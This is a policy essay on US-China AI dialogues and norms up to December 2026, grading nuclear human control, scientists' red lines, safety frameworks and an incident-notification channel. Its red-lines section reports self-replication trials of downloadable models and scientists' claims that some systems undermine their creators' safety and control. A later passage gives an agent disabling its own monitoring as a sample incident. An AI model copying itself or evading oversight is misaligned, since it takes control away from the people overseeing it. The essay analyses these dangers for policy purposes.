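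Xi's visit to Washington later that week produced a very limited agreement on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the dialogue and a channel for incidents, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed them, but neither side published any rules for using the channel. The announcement came hours after Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote on 25 September, in *Before the first AI crisis*, that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement.

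The two announcements use different names for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the website ChinaTechNews, quotes both. The White House refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and to "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council writes "AI" in both places. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The difference may be harmless, but an official looking for an excuse could argue that a fault in an ordinary model was not an SI incident, because researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people.

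Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to cover good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

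Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting amid new friction over advanced chips. In early December it was still unclear whether the AI dialogue promised for November had met separately from the summit. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

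### Human control of nuclear weapons

The Lima statement is the clearest commitment on AI that the two governments have made together. It is short but specific enough that a system launching a missile on its own would violate it. Both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting.

Participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had been discussing military AI for five years by then, so they could have helped their governments agree on this point. Because they meet in private, outsiders cannot tell whether or when they agreed on it themselves before their governments did.

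The American half of the commitment predates the Lima statement and clearly came from American policy. The Biden administration promised in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar promise. In December 2024 Congress wrote into law that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. China's main public commitment is the joint statement, so the two states have adopted the norm to different degrees.

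Both sides probably do keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. No leader has much reason to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, and Chinese leaders have always kept tight control of their weapons. Each president promised something he presumably wanted to do anyway, so self-interest explains the norm at least as well as contact between scientists does.

Neither government has promised to keep AI out of the earlier steps. Software might sort satellite warnings, judge which are real and recommend a response. A president with a few minutes to decide would still control the launch, but might have little basis for disagreeing with the recommendation. Outsiders cannot see how either country handles this, because the systems involved are among its most secret.

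Neither government has renounced the commitment, despite a change of American president and the trade war of 2025. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described a broader commitment, but his description was inconsistent. In a single sentence quoted by AsiaOne, he moved from human involvement in "any military decisions" to a ban on autonomy in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target might break the first rule but not the second.

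The presidents also missed an obvious chance to repeat the Lima commitment. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) highlights points on nuclear war, fuel, international courts and reform of the United Nations, but none on AI.

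### Red lines on dangerous behaviour

Scientists agreed on a set of red lines for AI in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They also agreed that no system should seek undue power, substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. Finally, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other red lines.

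The signatories published the Beijing text in English and Chinese, and it is specific enough to violate, so it passes the test of statement better than most diplomatic texts. Problems appeared in practice. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that downloadable models from Meta and Alibaba had copied themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials respectively. The researchers had told the models to do this and given them the necessary software tools, so this was not an escape. But the text covers what a system is able to do, so on a strict reading both Meta, an American company, and Alibaba, a Chinese one, had violated it.

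By July 2025, only sixteen months after the Beijing meeting, the scientists no longer believed that AI systems were staying within the red lines. In Shanghai they stated that some systems already had the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. They asked for red lines that others could verify and an international body to coordinate standards.

No developer is known to have stopped or redesigned a model because of the red lines. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety policies that cover some of the same dangers, which can look like adoption. But these policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and a company that reaches one must generally take stronger precautions and may then continue, whereas the Beijing signatories wanted nobody to build such systems at all.

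Neither state has adopted the red lines. According to IDAIS, Chinese officials who heard the proposal in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the organisers' account of a polite meeting. In September 2025 a wider group of scientists and politicians asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Washington and Beijing have announced no red lines among the outcomes of this year's summits.

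The dialogues also probably did not create the agreement among the scientists. In May 2023, five months before the first IDAIS meeting, Bengio, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The dialogues probably turned a worry they already shared into specific wording, which is useful.

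### Safety frameworks and testing

A safety framework is a developer's published account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. At Ditchley Park on 31 October 2023, the scientists asked that developers share risk assessments and risk management policies with governments and submit to independent audits.

Some developers and governments had already adopted safety measures. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023. On 30 October, the day before the date of the scientists' statement, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results. The first dialogue therefore cannot explain either step. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so domestic politics ended the reporting requirement without any dispute with China.

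The case for contact is stronger on the Chinese side. Zhipu's Zhang Peng signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024. Ten weeks later, before an AI summit in Seoul, Zhipu became the only company from mainland China among the first 16 to promise a safety framework. But it had not published one by the deadline, a summit in Paris in February 2025. Other influences could also explain the promise, since the British and South Korean governments organised the pledge and a young company looking for foreign customers had commercial reasons to join.

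In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a separate set of safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangers before release and to be more open about risks. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised more, since they also pledged not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below a stated threshold.

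The strongest link between a dialogue and a published framework is at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. Two of its researchers signed the Venice statement, and it helped host the Shanghai meeting of July 2025. That month it published a framework for managing severe risks, written with the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, and tested a range of models against it. Work on the framework must have started well before the July meeting, but the Venice dialogue could easily have influenced it. A convener could settle whether it did by asking the two researchers when they first proposed a framework and who objected.

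Chinese companies still vary a lot in what they publish about safety. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 but published a detailed safety evaluation only that September, in a journal article. The evaluation is useful to researchers, but because it appeared after millions of people had started using the model, it cannot show that DeepSeek would have held R1 back over safety problems.

China's government has required security assessments for public generative AI services since August 2023, before any of the statements in the table. Officials mainly wanted to control what the models write, including about politics, so the rule shows that the state can make companies test models but not that it shares the scientists' reasons. In the United States, some states have passed laws on frontier developers, but Congress has not passed a national one. Each country has thus adopted part of the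 norm for its own reasons.

Outsiders can easily check whether a framework exists, but seldom whether a company followed it. The practice has outlasted the 2025 trade war, since Chinese institutions kept publishing afterwards, but most of it never depended on good relations.

### Notification of serious incidents

At Ditchley Park the scientists also recommended that governments track AI incidents, and in Venice they proposed emergency agreements between states. Neither proposal was quite a request for a direct line between Washington and Beijing. The channel announced in September 2026 is close enough to their ideas that they may have influenced it, but it looks much more like the telephone link that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis, which officials could have thought of without a scientific dialogue.

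China agreed within a week of Bessent's proposal in Manhattan. Supporters of dialogue could take the speed as a sign that years of unofficial talks had made the idea familiar, but Beijing may have agreed quickly because the proposal committed it to almost nothing. Berkowitz reports that it was unclear which incidents would call for using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

No public evidence shows that either government has used the channel. Compliance with a notification norm is also hard to check, because silence could mean that nothing has happened or that someone is hiding an incident. A government would learn that the other had failed to report an incident only if it discovered the incident by other means, and the public might not learn of it even then. News of an incident in a widely used model may leak, but news of one inside a military laboratory probably would not.

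Scientists could help most with defining a reportable incident. Suppose a convener invents 20 incidents, such as the theft of an unreleased model, an agent that disables its own monitoring, or a fault that affects hospitals in only one country. An American team and a Chinese team separately mark the ones they would report. Both mark the same 8 and leave out the same 6, and each marks 3 that the other leaves out. They agree on 14 of the 20, or 70 per cent.

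Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Each team marked 11 of the 20, so two teams marking cases at random at that rate would agree on about 50 per cent of them. Jacob Cohen, the statistician whose benchmarks for effect sizes appeared earlier, also devised a measure that allows for this, called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.505}{1 - 0.505} \approx 0.39$$

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A score of 0.39 would suggest that the teams roughly agree on what counts as a serious incident but would often be surprised by each other's judgments. The six disputed cases would make a good agenda for the next meeting, and officials could use the final list without acknowledging its source. With only 20 cases the score is imprecise, so the teams' arguments over particular incidents would be more useful than the score.

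### The grades

These grades apply to the position in early December 2026.

| Candidate norm | Both sides state it | Both sides practise it | Both states adopt it | Outsiders can check it | It survives a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Yes | Probably | Partly | No | Partly |
| Red lines on dangerous behaviour | Yes, but only scientists | No | No | For downloadable models | Nothing yet to survive |
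| Safety frameworks and testing | Yes | Unevenly | Partly | Publication, but seldom compliance | Partly |
| Notification of incidents | In outline | No known case | Announced but not defined | No | Not yet tested |

States mostly refrain from nuclear testing even though the legal basis for this restraint is weak, and a network of sensors would catch any large violation. For AI, by contrast, scientists and governments have plenty of texts, but practice is patchy and nobody has an equivalent of the sensors. Another statement would therefore improve the grades very little, while a tested way of checking a laboratory's claims could improve every grade except the one in the first row.

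Readers could dispute some of the grades. A reader who considers an agreement between two presidents an official act in itself would give human control of nuclear use a full pass on adoption. Someone who distrusts both militaries would change the grade on practice from "probably" to "unknown", and no public evidence could prove them wrong.

### Whether the dialogues prepared the ground

On one reading of this record, the scientists went first and the governments followed. The Brookings-Tsinghua participants discussed military AI five years before the Lima statement. IDAIS scientists briefed senior Chinese officials in March 2024 and July 2025. In London they warned about cyberattacks a few months before the two governments agreed to alert each other to incidents.

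Some people also take part in more than one dialogue, as one would expect if they carried ideas between them. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, helped start the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. She has the kind of access to government that Millionshchikov had.

On the other reading, events and national interests led to the September agreement, rather than contact between scientists. ChinaTechNews says the agreement followed weeks of growing calls from prominent figures in technology and politics for tighter rules on AI. Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, so Washington has its own reason to want a way to raise the subject. Trade negotiators reached the agreement while preparing for a summit, where governments need results to announce.

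That governments agreed to something scientists had recommended is less impressive than it sounds, because scientists have recommended so many things. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the dialogues influenced the incident channel and that they did not. If they did, scientists must have proposed something like it. If they did not, there was still perhaps an 80 per cent chance that one of their many statements would contain a similar idea. The probability of influence then rises only slightly:

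$$P(\text{influence} \mid \text{earlier proposal}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.56$$

The figures are guesses, but any reasonable ones give a similar result. Comparing what governments accepted with what they ignored is more informative. The scientists worked hardest on the red lines, and neither state adopted any. They also asked for a third of research spending to go to safety, and for an international body to coordinate verification. The two governments instead agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, which the United States had already promised on its own, and on a channel that does not yet require anyone to report anything. These were the least demanding options available. If contact had been driving policy, the governments should have accepted at least one of the more demanding requests.

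Supporters of dialogue can fairly reply that agreements that require little of either side usually come first, and that IDAIS, which turned three in October 2026, has not had long. A funder who closed it now for lack of results would be applying a standard that the talks before the ABM Treaty would also have failed.

Still, the evidence so far suggests that interests and events were the main cause and that the dialogues played a supporting role. The dialogues have probably given officials some vocabulary and a few people to call, and they may have influenced how one important Chinese laboratory tests its models. There is no good evidence that they changed any decision by either government, though the wording of the incident channel's rules could still provide some.
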